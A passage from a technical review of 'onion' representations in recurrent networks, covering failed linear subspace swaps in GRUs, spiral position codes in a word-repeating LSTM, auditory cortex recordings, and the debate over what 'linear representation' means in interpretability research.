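| bb | ab | ab | 1 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| bb | aa | ab | 0.71 | 0.5 to 0.86 |

No single factor works for both the first and third rows. Even the best choice, about 0.83, gives the right output for only 10 of the 16 combinations of base and source, including the four where base and source are identical. More tokens and longer lists create more such conflicts.

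More generally, changing b to a in the first position changes the state by a − b, and in the second position by 0.4(a − b). A swap of the first position has to copy the first change completely and ignore the second. No linear map can do this, because a linear map that preserves a − b also preserves 0.4(a − b).

In this code, a threshold is enough to identify the first token, but swapping a token requires separating its layer from everything beneath it.

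### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes that a token has the same direction at every position. If each position had its own directions, P could keep one set and remove the other. In small GRUs, the success of the onion edit supports this assumption, because the edit uses one vector per token at all positions. Swaps can also fail when the assumption does not hold exactly. In the LSTM that Momeni and colleagues studied, a token's direction turned gradually with position, and single-position swaps still mostly failed.

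A second assumption is that the swap copies values from the source state. The onion edit instead uses learned token vectors, whose difference here is exactly the (1, −1) that the swap could not produce. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because for the edit the researcher specifies which token to remove and which to insert, whereas the swap uses only the two states.

A swap could get the same information by decoding the states first. Csordás and colleagues describe a version that decodes both states layer by layer into lists of tokens, exchanges one token and adds the layers back together. They show that this is equivalent to their edit if the decoding is correct. The decoding picks the largest entry at each step, which is not a linear operation, so the proof about linear swaps does not apply to this version.

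However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% on a language task in models with random, untrained weights. A successful nonlinear swap is therefore informative only if the map is restricted enough that the swap could have failed.

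The proof also assumes that all dimensions share a single scale at each position. This is true of the toy model but not of a trained GRU, where every unit has its own gate.

### When dimensions decay at different rates

Suppose two units store the same two-token list, with a coded as +1 and b as −1. Both units hold the first token at scale 1, but the first unit holds the second token at 0.2 and the second unit holds it at 0.8. If t₁ and t₂ are the two token values, the state is

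```
h = t₁ (1, 1) + t₂ (0.2, 0.8)
```

The positions now have different directions, (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.8), so a linear map can separate them. The first token's value is (4h₁ − h₂)/3 and the second's is (h₂ − h₁)/0.6. In the swap that failed before, the base ba is now (−0.8, −0.2) and the source ab is (0.8, 0.2). Changing the base's first token from −1 to +1 adds 2 × (1, 1), which gives (1.2, 1.8), the state for aa.

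This requires a slanted projection, because the two directions meet at 31 degrees. As the rates become more different, the angle grows until each position has its own slot:

| Scales in unit 1 | Scales in unit 2 | Angle between positions | Exact swap of one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 0° | impossible |
| 1, 0.35 | 1, 0.45 | 7° | slanted only, very sensitive to error |
| 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.8 | 31° | slanted only |
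| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 90° | rotation |

Separate subspaces and a pure onion code are thus the two ends of a continuum. Near the onion end, a swap is possible in theory but sensitive to small errors. With scales of 0.35 and 0.45, an error of 0.01 in one unit shifts the second token's value by 0.1, compared with 0.017 for scales of 0.2 and 0.8. The gate patterns are consistent with this continuum. The 64-unit GRU's gradual gates suggest similar rates, which would place it near the onion end, while the 1,024-unit GRU's sharp gates place it at the separate-subspaces end.

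*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the general condition for extracting tokens from a state with a linear map. It describes a state as a sum of tensor products, one per position, each combining a token vector with a position vector. A linear map can extract the token at every position if and only if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In an onion code with one scale per position, each position vector is a single number, such as 1, 0.4 or 0.16. These numbers are multiples of one another, so they are not linearly independent.

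Giving each dimension its own scale turns these numbers into longer vectors, but independence is then no longer enough. As Momeni and colleagues point out, multiplying a token vector by a scale vector coordinate by coordinate keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product. The state also needs enough dimensions for every position's token differences. If the differences among 30 tokens span 29 directions, nine positions need 261 dimensions, so a 64-unit state could fully separate only two positions. A network can avoid this limit by using fewer directions for its tokens. Single-token swaps reached 100% in 128-unit GRUs without feedback, where each position had at most about 14 dimensions on average.

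The condition is also less clear-cut in trained networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that extraction can be accurate even when position vectors are not independent. Conversely, a state can be a sum of token-and-position terms without being easy to read. Zhang and McCoy trained recurrent networks with 256 units to copy or reverse lists of six tokens, then replaced each stored state with a fitted tensor product. The networks' output was still correct 99.97% of the time on average, but linear probes were noticeably less accurate at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws the same distinction between representing features linearly and being able to read them linearly.

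### A check on the search method

The proof concerns an idealized code, so it cannot establish why the swaps failed in trained GRUs. The search has to find a rotation and an assignment at the same time, and training might have settled on a poor solution. Csordás and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to networks trained without feedback. It reached 95% on pairs in the 64-unit networks without feedback, compared with 1% in those with feedback, so the search can succeed in a state of this size.

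The check is less convincing for single tokens, where results at width 64 averaged 37% but varied widely between runs. But Csordás and colleagues point out that if single tokens had their own subspaces, the pair test would also succeed. Copying the neighbors' subspaces as well changes nothing when the source has the same neighbors. The 1% on pairs therefore counts against both hypotheses. Width 48 has no comparable check, because pair swaps reached only 18% even without feedback, and those networks made more errors on the task itself.

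The search also considered only rotations, but Grant and colleagues found GRU counts that a slanted map could move and a rotation mostly could not. The search might therefore have missed slanted position subspaces in a 64-unit GRU. This is unlikely because the linear probe failed on the networks with feedback, though it worked well on those without. A linear probe can use directions at any angle, so it should normally have been able to read the tokens if a slanted map could isolate every one. A direct test would repeat the swaps with a slanted map, including at the middle widths. There it could also distinguish overlapping neighbors, which a slanted map can separate, from pairs that have their own code.

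### Erasing, steering and sparse dictionaries

Csordás and colleagues list other methods that rely on linear features, including erasing a subspace and building sparse dictionaries of directions, but they did not try these on their GRUs. The consequences below therefore come from the toy model, except where a measured result is given.

Erasure removes the part of a state that lies along some direction, so that the network can no longer use the corresponding information. In the two-token example, the direction that distinguishes a from b is (1, −1). Removing it turns all four states into (0.7, 0.7), so erasing the second token also erases the first. Removing only the direction for a turns the state for ab into (0, 0.4). From this state, the toy model outputs b, subtracts it to leave (0, −0.6), and then outputs a, so the erased token still appears in the output but in the wrong place.

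Checking an erasure with a linear probe could also be misleading. In the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe fails even before the erasure, although the state contains the list, so a low probe score afterward would not show that the list was gone.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the state to change the network's behavior. Researchers usually choose a direction and then adjust the strength. In an onion code, the strength also determines which position changes:

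| Starting list | Vector added | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb | 0.4 × (1, −1) | (0.4, 1) | ba |
| bb | 1 × (1, −1) | (1, 0.4) | ab |
| bb | 1.4 × (1, −1) | (1.4, 0) | aa |
| ba | 0.4 × (1, −1) | (0.8, 0.6) | ab |

The last row applies the strength for the second position to a list that already has the token a in second place, and this changes both tokens. Steering can therefore work on this code, but only if the researcher knows the position and the token already there. The onion edit meets both conditions, and its success in small GRUs has been measured, while the effect of steering at one fixed strength is a prediction.

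Sparse autoencoders rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) defines them so that the amount of each direction is zero or positive. For the toy code, the natural dictionary has one direction per token. The states for ab and ba then use the same two directions in different amounts, so a researcher who looks only at which directions are active could not tell the lists apart.

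A dictionary with separate entries for "a in first place" and "a in second place" would avoid this problem, but in a pure onion code both entries would have the same direction. Zhang and McCoy built such a dictionary for sentences in transformers, with one entry for each word in each grammatical role. It captured about 96% of the variation in the states on average, but their method works only if the roles can be separated.

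Later tokens also contribute very little to the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, which is how closely it reconstructs the state. For nine different tokens at γ = 0.4, the first three account for 99.6% of the state's squared length, so a dictionary could lose the other six and still score almost perfectly.

Extracting directions one at a time comes closer to peeling. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends one such method, matching pursuit, for concepts whose directions overlap too much to extract in a single step. Matching pursuit picks the best-fitting direction, subtracts as much of that direction as it can, and continues with the remainder. Given the state for b, a, b, it would remove all 1.16 of b at once and then 0.4 of a. Peeling uses a known scale for each position, so it leaves 0.16 of b for the third step.

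## Magnitude combined with rotation in an LSTM that repeats English words

Csordás and colleagues trained their GRUs on random lists, in which any token could follow any other. Words are more constrained, since consonants and vowels tend to alternate, many sound sequences never occur, and some words are far more common than others. Momeni and colleagues tested whether a network trained on English words also stores order by scale. They found decreasing scales, but a phoneme (a single speech sound) also changed direction with its position in the word, a combination they call a spiral.

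*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of two LSTMs with 128 units each. The encoder reads a word one phoneme at a time and passes its final state to the decoder, which has to produce the same phonemes in order. Each phoneme the decoder produces becomes its next input, which provides the feedback that peeling requires. Of the 42 vocabulary entries, 39 are phonemes and the rest are presumably markers, such as the one that starts a word.

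Dager and colleagues trained networks on the 30,000 most frequent English words, presenting common words more often. They selected the smallest network that repeated all 30,000 words perfectly. It also repeated 97.25% of pseudowords such as "quab" and "curroxima", so it does more than retrieve memorized words.

### How each phoneme changes the state

Momeni and colleagues joined the hidden state and the cell state into one vector z of 256 numbers and measured how much each phoneme changed it:

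```
Δz_i = z_i - z_{i-1}
```

For /gum/, the third change is the state after /gum/ minus the state after /gu/. In an onion representation, these changes should be smaller at later positions, and a given phoneme should always change the state in the same direction.

As predicted, the first phoneme caused the largest change, and later phonemes caused smaller ones. Three encoders with random, untrained weights showed no such decline, so the decline results from training and not from the LSTM equations alone.

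The directions only partly fit the prediction. Changes caused by two consonants tended to point in similar directions, as did changes caused by two vowels, while changes caused by a consonant and a vowel were close to perpendicular. Direction therefore carries information about which phoneme the network has read. But changes caused by the same phoneme at two positions pointed in similar directions only when the positions were close together. The similarity fell with distance until the directions were almost perpendicular.

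This measurement does not isolate the new phoneme completely. In the cell state, the change is

```
c_t - c_{t-1} = i_t ⊙ g_t - (1 - f_t) ⊙ c_{t-1}
```

The last term is the older content that the cell forgets at this step, and it depends on the earlier phonemes. So does the candidate g_t, through the hidden state. A phoneme's direction could therefore vary because different sounds came before it. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement cannot separate this influence from a systematic rotation, and they edited the state to tell the two apart.

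### Three formulas for the scale

The edit is the one used on the GRUs: the difference between the new and old phonemes' vectors, multiplied by the scale for position p, here written φ(p). The three main versions differ only in the formula for that scale:

```
onion     φ(p) = g γ^p + β p + b
decay     φ(p) = s(p) = g γ^p + b      with g > 0 and 0 < γ < 1
spiral    φ(p) = R(p) s(p)
```

As before, each dimension has its own parameters. The linear term in the onion formula allows the scale to grow with position. The decay formula drops that term, so each scale falls steadily toward a baseline b. The spiral formula then applies a rotation R(p), which groups the 256 dimensions into 128 pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the position:

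```
φ_1 = s_1 cos(pω) - s_2 sin(pω)
φ_2 = s_1 sin(pω) + s_2 cos(pω)
```

Each pair has its own learned angle per position, ω. The onion formula has 1,024 learned parameters that don't depend on the phoneme, the decay formula has 768, and the spiral formula has 896.

To see what the rotation adds, suppose that one pair has the scales 0.2 + 2 × 0.5^p and 0, and turns by 30 degrees per position:

| Position | Decay | Decay with rotation |
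|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.20, 0) | (1.04, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0) | (0.35, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.45, 0) | (0, 0.45) |
| 4 | (0.33, 0) | (−0.16, 0.28) |
| 5 | (0.26, 0) | (−0.23, 0.13) |
| 6 | (0.23, 0) | (−0.23, 0) |

Under pure decay, positions 5 and 6 differ by only 0.03 because both are close to the baseline. With the rotation, they are 0.13 apart because the angle keeps changing at a steady rate after the magnitude has leveled off.

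The formula rotates the scale vector, not the phoneme's own vector. If two phonemes differ by (1, 1) in this pair of coordinates, the edit turns by 30 degrees per position. If they differ by (1, 0), the edit stays on the first coordinate, where it shrinks and then changes sign. Each coordinate's scale therefore oscillates and fades with position. With many coordinates oscillating at different rates, the same phoneme's vectors at two distant positions can still be nearly perpendicular.

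An LSTM's gates are never negative, so they cannot produce the sign changes. The candidate has to change sign instead, so it must depend on the previous hidden state as well as on the phoneme.

### Replacing one phoneme

To make test pairs, Momeni and colleagues took a training word, picked a position at random and replaced its phoneme with a random one. Changing the vowel of "plant", for example, can give "plint". The encoder read one member of the pair, and after the edit the decoder had to output the other with every phoneme correct. The unedited network could repeat both members, so any failure came from the edit. Some tests used pairs of real words instead. The shares of successful edits were:

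| Method | Real word to pseudoword | Pseudoword to real word | Real word to real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, single positions | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.568 |
| DAS, neighboring pairs | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.704 |
| Onion edit | 0.631 | 0.901 | 0.994 |
| Spiral edit | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.996 |

The spiral edit's advantage over the onion edit is largest when the target is a pseudoword. The two do about equally well at the first few positions, but the onion edit gets much worse from the fourth position onward, while the spiral edit declines gradually. A second signal for position should help most at these later positions, because the scales have become similar. The spiral edit uses only the position and the two phonemes, so its advantage cannot come from information about the surrounding sounds.

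The spiral formula differs from the onion formula in two ways, since it removes the linear term and adds a rotation. Testing all four combinations separates the two changes:

| Scale | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential plus linear | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Pure decay | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Momeni and colleagues conclude that rotation helps only when the scale decays steadily. They suggest that the linear term already makes the direction drift, so adding rotation makes the formula too flexible. But the onion formula with rotation becomes the spiral when β is 0, so it could in principle do just as well. Its lower score reflects how well training fitted the formula and is weak evidence about the LSTM's code. The increase from 0.64 to 0.72 is better evidence for the rotation.

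Edits with no formula for position give a further comparison. One version learns a separate scale vector for every position and succeeds in 0.773 of cases. Others build each position's scale vector as a weighted sum of a few shared vectors:

| Scale | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| One shared vector | 0.635 |
| Onion | 0.650 |
| Linear term and constant only | 0.658 |
| Two shared vectors | 0.723 |
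| Spiral | 0.729 |
| Eight shared vectors | 0.780 |

With one shared vector, positions can differ only by a single number, as in the toy onion model, so the direction cannot turn. Magnitude alone is therefore enough for most of the successful edits. A second shared vector lets the scale vector move within a plane and brings the score close to the spiral's. Plots of the unconstrained edit also show a rotation, although no formula imposes one. A more general rotation that can mix any of the 256 dimensions reached only 0.721.

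In the LSTM, the linear scale does as well as either exponential formula without rotation, whereas in the small GRUs, restricting the scale to equal steps reduced success from 87% to 21%. The LSTM edits therefore provide no comparable evidence that the scale shrinks by a constant factor at each position.

Differences of a few points also depend on how training starts. In these comparisons, each phoneme's vector started as its average Δz. When the spiral edit started from the network's own input vectors instead, its score rose from 0.720 to 0.807, above the best unconstrained edit in the table (0.780). Adding the rotation raised the score by about as much. The comparison between formulas is fair because they all started the same way, but the unconstrained score is not a true upper limit.

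### Real words and impossible words

When both words are real, the onion and spiral edits are almost equally accurate, at 0.994 and 0.996. This may be because the decoder has learned these exact words, so a slightly wrong state can still lead it to the intended one. Another possible reason is that words with a real neighbor one phoneme away, such as "gum" and "gun", are mostly short, so few edits fall at the late positions where rotation helps. The causal evidence for rotation therefore comes mainly from sequences outside the network's training vocabulary.

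The same column weakens the case against separate subspaces. Single-position swaps never succeeded when the target was a pseudoword, but they succeeded in 0.568 of cases between real words. Some imperfect swaps may succeed because of the decoder's familiarity with the target. The changing directions may also help, because a subspace can partly separate two positions whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Swaps are also at a disadvantage, because the source sequence is random outside the copied positions and the encoder was trained only on English words.

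Success also depended on phonotactics, the patterns that determine which sound sequences a language allows. For the spiral edit, accuracy rose as Momeni and colleagues removed unusual targets:

| Targets kept | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| All | 0.722 |
| Consonant and vowel pattern occurs in training words | 0.743 |
| Every pair of neighboring phonemes occurs in training words | 0.772 |
| Every run of three phonemes occurs in training words | 0.866 |

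They interpret this as evidence that the statistics of English shape the code for position. The decoder could also produce this effect by tending to turn slightly wrong states into familiar sequences. The strictest filter may also change which positions remain in the test. Replacing a phoneme in the middle of a long word creates three new runs of three phonemes, while replacing the first or last creates only one. The filter is therefore more likely to keep edits to the first or last position, and the scale is largest at the first. With all filters applied, the onion edit reached 0.815 and the spiral 0.866, so the rotation still helped, but by less.

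### Storage in the cell state

In further tests, the LSTM's cell state and hidden state were edited separately, using eight shared vectors and all the filters. Editing only the cell state worked in 88.8% of cases, compared with 89.9% for editing both. Editing only the hidden state never worked. In the cell-only test, the decoder usually produced the new word even though it still received the hidden state for the old one. The order of the phonemes is therefore mainly in the cell state, which is also where LSTMs keep their counters.

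An LSTM can produce decreasing scales more simply than a GRU because its input and forget gates are separate. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate takes the values 1, 0.4 and 0.16 in turn, each phoneme enters at a smaller scale without shrinking the earlier ones.

These results come from one trained network, with one width and one language. Momeni and colleagues doubt that the same code appears at every size, since the wide GRUs of Csordás and colleagues used a separate subspace for each position. They propose testing whether the angle between positions grows toward 90 degrees as width increases. A first step would be to repeat the analysis on the ten other networks of the same width that Dager and colleagues trained from different random starts.

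### Recordings from human auditory cortex

In the second part of the study, Momeni and colleagues looked for decreasing magnitudes in the brain. They used recordings from 20 people with electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring, who listened to 152 short sentences. They analyzed the 59 electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus, a region of auditory cortex, that responded to speech, which came from 9 of the participants. At each electrode, they averaged high-frequency activity, a proxy for the firing of nearby neurons, over each phoneme.

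They then subtracted the response to the previous phoneme, as they had done with the LSTM's states. They excluded the first phoneme of every word and the first word of every sentence, which left 1,110 changes. The changes got smaller later in a word, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between size and position. Their directions were weakly similar within consonants and within vowels, and nearly perpendicular between the two classes.

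Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds cause weaker brain responses. To control for this, the analysis estimated each phoneme's surprisal from a pronouncing dictionary. A phoneme with a one-in-four chance of coming next has a surprisal of 2 bits. Predictability does not explain the decline, because it appeared in all four groups of phonemes sorted by surprisal, apart from a rise at the fourth position in the most surprising group.

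The link to memory is less certain. The LSTM's state after /gum/ still contains the /g/, but brain activity could change with every sound even if it retained nothing of the earlier ones. *Dynamics of auditory word form encoding in human speech cortex* reports that activity in this region drops sharply at word boundaries and then tracks relative time within the word. If activity recovered quickly after each drop and then leveled off, that alone would make the changes largest early in the word. Excluding the first phonemes also leaves out the position where the LSTM's changes were largest. As Momeni and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation does not show that the brain uses magnitude to read out position.

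They also did not test the rotation in the brain, which would require many repetitions of the same phonemes at several positions. *Latent neural dynamics encode temporal context in speech* (Stephen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported rotating patterns in the same region. But these patterns followed the starts of sentences and of vowels within syllables, so they do not show that a phoneme's direction rotates with its position in a word.

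A different account relies on elapsed time. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* (Gwilliams, King and colleagues, 2022), magnetic recordings from 21 listeners contained information about the three most recent phonemes at once. A phoneme's features remained detectable for about 300 milliseconds, but each pattern of activity was informative for only about 80. Because the pattern for each phoneme kept changing, the time since the phoneme began could be decoded from it. The brain could use that time to tell which sound came first, without assigning a smaller magnitude to later positions.

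Recordings from people preparing to speak are closer to the LSTM's task, because the speaker has to store the whole word before output begins. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) recorded from two people with paralysis who prepared nonsense words containing three consonants. In one area, the patterns for the same consonant had a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the second and third consonant positions, and 0.30 between the first and second. There was no significant similarity between the first and third in any area. Similarity also falls with distance in the LSTM, but the cortical result could equally come from separate slots that overlap with their neighbors. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues note that a decoder could benefit from subtracting one position's contribution before reading another, as peeling does.

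### Primacy gradients in serial recall

In the psychological models of recall that resemble peeling, the first item has the strongest activation, and activation weakens with each later item. Hurlstone calls this pattern a primacy gradient in *Serial Recall*, and Momeni and colleagues identify the onion representation as an example of it.

The rotation resembles position marking, in which each item is linked to the current state of a gradually changing internal signal. Replaying the signal at recall activates the items in order. In the OSCAR model, oscillators produce the signal, and the links weaken exponentially from one item to the next. OSCAR therefore combines a changing signal with decreasing strength, much as the spiral does.

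People recall the first items in a list best, and the last item slightly better than those just before it. The LSTM similarly made most of its errors in the middle of words. Momeni and colleagues explain that the first phoneme is stored at the largest scale, while the last is small but has no later phonemes to interfere with it. This explains the last phoneme's advantage only if the network can read it out reliably. Under peeling, errors in removing the earlier layers would accumulate and make the last phoneme the hardest to read. This network's error pattern is also based on only 11 mistakes, since it repeated 97.25% of 400 pseudowords correctly, although the ten additional networks gave similar results.

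Ordering errors could distinguish the onion code from the usual psychological models. When people recall the second item of a list first, they are about twice as likely to produce the skipped first item next as to continue with the third. A primacy gradient predicts this because the first item is still the strongest. The toy onion model predicts it too. For the list a, b, c, its state is (1, 0.4, 0.16), and wrongly producing b first leaves (1, −0.6, 0.16), so a comes next. But the model then subtracts a at the second position's scale, which leaves (0.6, −0.6, 0.16), so it produces a again, whereas a model that fully suppresses each recalled item would produce c.

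## In what sense these codes are non-linear, and what a trained edit proves

Csordás and colleagues describe the onion representation as nonlinear, yet its formula is a weighted sum of token vectors. Both descriptions are correct, because "linear" can mean at least three different things about a code:

- The code is additive if the state is a sum of contributions, one for each variable, and each contribution depends only on the value of its own variable.
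- The code is readable if a linear readout can recover every variable.
- The code is separable if every variable has its own subspace, so that replacing the contents of that subspace changes that variable and no other.

### Scoring the codes

| Code | Additive | Readable | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspaces | yes | yes | yes |
| Counter with a fixed step | yes | yes | yes, if nothing else uses its direction |
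| Count stored by repeated halving | yes | no | yes, if nothing else uses its direction |
| Onion representation | yes | first token only | no |

Separate subspaces have all three properties by design. A counter has them because a count of n contributes n times a fixed vector, a dot product returns n, and copying the value along that line transfers the count. This holds for an LSTM's cell state but not for its hidden state, where tanh squashes the count.

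A network can store a count along a single line in its state without making the count linearly readable. For example, if the network halves a value with each count, it stores 1, 2 and 3 as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Copying this value from one run to another transfers the count, but no weighted sum of the state returns 1, 2 and 3, because the gaps between the values shrink.

An onion representation is additive because the token at position j contributes s_j x_j, whatever the other tokens are. It is not readable because a linear readout that returns 1 when a is in first place does not return 0 when a is in a later place. With γ = 0.4 and perpendicular token vectors, it returns 0.4 when a is in second place and 0.16 when a is in third. Rescaling it to return 1 for second place makes it return 2.5 for first place. Adding a threshold makes the readout work for the first token but not for later ones.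 The code is not separable either, since no projection can preserve a vector and also map 0.4 times that vector to zero.

These scores apply to a pure onion code, which has one scale per position. In a trained GRU, every unit has its own scale, so the state can be readable and separable to some degree.

### What linear decoding costs

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* quantifies the difference between additive and readable codes. Suppose a layer stores m possible features as a weighted sum of vectors, and at most k of them are active at once. If the decoder can be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If a dot product has to recover each feature, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and about k² log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with a nonlinear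 decoder and roughly quadruples them with a linear one.

A readout for one feature also picks up a little interference from every other active feature, so with k features active, each overlap has to stay below about 1/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k².

These bounds do not explain why small GRUs use the onion code. With nine active features out of 270 combinations of token and position, the lower bound applies only if the readout can be off by more than about 3.7, which is too large an error to distinguish 0 from 1, the only values a feature can take. Also, 64-unit GRUs trained without feedback learned a code that a linear probe could mostly read.

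The standard nonlinear decoder for such sums, which finds the feature strengths with the smallest total that reproduce the state, would also fail on the onion code. The state 0.4a matches both "a in second place" at strength 1 and "a in first place" at strength 0.4. The decoder picks the smaller strength and gets the position wrong. Peeling avoids this error because it treats each token as either present at full strength or absent.

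### The case for a counterexample

Csordás and colleagues take the strong linear representation hypothesis to mean that linear encodings are entirely sufficient to analyze a network mechanistically. If so, each position in the list should have its own subspace, where a researcher can read or change it directly. The onion code has no such subspaces, because any direction cuts across several layers of the onion.

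They also write down the features that a researcher would need instead. One function turns the state into a list of token vectors plus a remainder, and its inverse turns the list back into a state:

```
state to features:   h  →  (x_1, x_2, ..., x_L, remainder)     needs a decoder
features to state:   h  =  s_1 x_1 + ... + s_L x_L + remainder  a weighted sum
```

Only the second function is linear. The network writes its memory by addition but cannot read it back with a linear map.

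The GRU is a good counterexample to the claim that directions are entirely sufficient. A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that the features are the tokens themselves, which do have directions. But the GRU has to output the tokens in order, so an analysis without their positions cannot explain how it performs the task.

Onion representations are a narrow counterexample to linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls them "patently non-linear", but adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Lee and colleagues also list circles and spirals in language models as counterexamples, though whether those count depends on the definition of linearity.

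### The case for filler-role binding

Paul Smolensky proposed a general way to store structures in vectors in 1990, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as tokens or words, each paired with a role, such as "first" or "subject". The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, and the state is the sum of these products. Separate subspaces and the onion code follow from the same formula with different role vectors:

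```
general form:         h = r_1 ⊗ f_1 + r_2 ⊗ f_2 + ...
separate subspaces:   r_1 = (1, 0),  r_2 = (0, 1)     ab gives (1, 0, 0, 1)
onion:                r_1 = 1,       r_2 = 0.4        ab gives (1, 0.4)
```

On this view, the onion code is a compressed form of an old, well-understood scheme. The compression makes the roles linearly dependent, and a linear decoder can no longer separate the fillers.

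In a 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues give evidence that trained networks use this general form. They studied GRUs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. Using a method that McCoy and others introduced for recurrent networks in 2019, they fitted a tensor product formula to the networks' stored states. They then gave the decoder the formula's vector in place of the real state and checked whether the output was still right.

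The best roles combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. With these, the decoders of ten GRUs trained to reverse lists gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time, and the average for copying was above 99%. A formula that gave every letter the same role failed, except on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, for which the input order is irrelevant. The 729 roles based on a letter's two neighbors did worse than the 21 combined positions, so the good fits do not come merely from having many adjustable numbers.

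An onion code in a GRU would need the same combined roles, because a token's scale also depends slightly on the length of the list. Giving the onion edit one scale for each combined role might therefore improve its accuracy.

But a good fit does not show whether a network uses an onion code or separate slots, because the method learns the role vectors and both codes have the required form. McCoy and colleagues were testing for binding in general, not for a particular set of roles.

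These researchers also do not conclude that such codes satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy define that hypothesis as the claim that a state is a plain sum of concept vectors, which would give the lists 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 the same state. They fix this with binding. The alternative is to treat every pair of token and position as a separate concept, but this requires a very large number of unrelated concepts.

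### Olah's definition

In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, tried to clarify what "linear" means. An earlier definition, which Olah had helped to write, combined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the mathematical claim much deeper, and gives it two requirements. Under "composition as addition", the vectors of features that occur together add up. Under "intensity as scaling", making a feature stronger multiplies its vector by a larger number.

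A feature with several dimensions can meet both requirements, so the circle of weekdays is no longer evidence against linearity. The paper that described the circle, first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, is now titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

How the onion code fares depends on what a researcher calls a feature:

- If the features are "a in first place", "a in second place" and so on, they add up but do not scale. Multiplying the vector for "a in first place" by 0.4 should give a weaker version of the same feature. It gives "a in second place" instead.
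- If there is one feature per token, whose intensity indicates how soon the token is due, both requirements hold. With perpendicular token vectors, a dot product even recovers each intensity.

The second choice moves the nonlinear step from the state to the decoding of a single number. For the list b, a, b, the intensity of b is 1.16, and to determine that b comes first and third, the network has to split this into 1 and 0.16, which no weighted sum can do.

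Olah also considered requiring that features be almost linearly readable, but was not confident that this belonged in the definition. With that requirement, position-specific features in an onion code would fail the definition on two counts. In a discussion below *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, who distinguished the strong and weak hypotheses, said that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions counts as evidence against the hypothesis, but that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue it. Smith called this a common move.

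### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to prevent that by making the hypothesis specific. A claim should name the model, the location within it, the feature, the data, the error measure and the largest error allowed. It should also state whether it concerns formation, meaning that a linear readout recovers the feature, or use, meaning that changing the representation changes the output accordingly.

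For the repeat task, one such claim would be that a linear readout of the final state of a 64-unit GRU trained with feedback identifies the third of up to nine random tokens at least 95% of the time. This can be false even if the same claim about the first token is true. Csordás and colleagues scored whole lists, so their results do not show whether the claim holds for each position separately.

The survey's own table shows how easy it is to define a feature imprecisely. It lists the feature in the GRUs as "token position", but the network stores which token is at each position, not the position itself. A researcher who probed for position alone would be testing for a different feature.

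The proposal defines use only for representations that have already passed the linear test for formation, so its definition excludes onion codes. Yet the small GRUs clearly use the tokens they store in these codes, since they have no other source for the output.

### Words and facts in the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* states the linear hypothesis as a weighted sum of feature vectors. An onion representation meets that definition, with the tokens as features and the scales as weights. It does not meet the definition used by Csordás and colleagues, which requires separate subspaces. Both definitions are compatible with any facts about the GRU, so no experiment would decide between them.

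The choice of definition does not affect whether the tokens' contributions add up, whether a linear readout can find the third token, or how many steps the network needs to reach it. A researcher who checks a state with linear tools will miss most of the list, even if the code is called additive.

How closely the small GRUs match the pure code is also a factual question. Their linear probe results are close to those expected from the pure code, but much of the evidence for additive layers comes from an edit that was itself trained. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily a trained edit could succeed even if the layers weren't additive.

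### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Researchers who use non-linear methods must contend with a theorem from the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues. It concerns a generalized version of DAS in which any invertible map can replace the rotation, and the map's inverse returns the swapped state to the network. The network counts as implementing a hypothesized algorithm if every swap changes the output as that algorithm predicts.

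Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map then always exists, for any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

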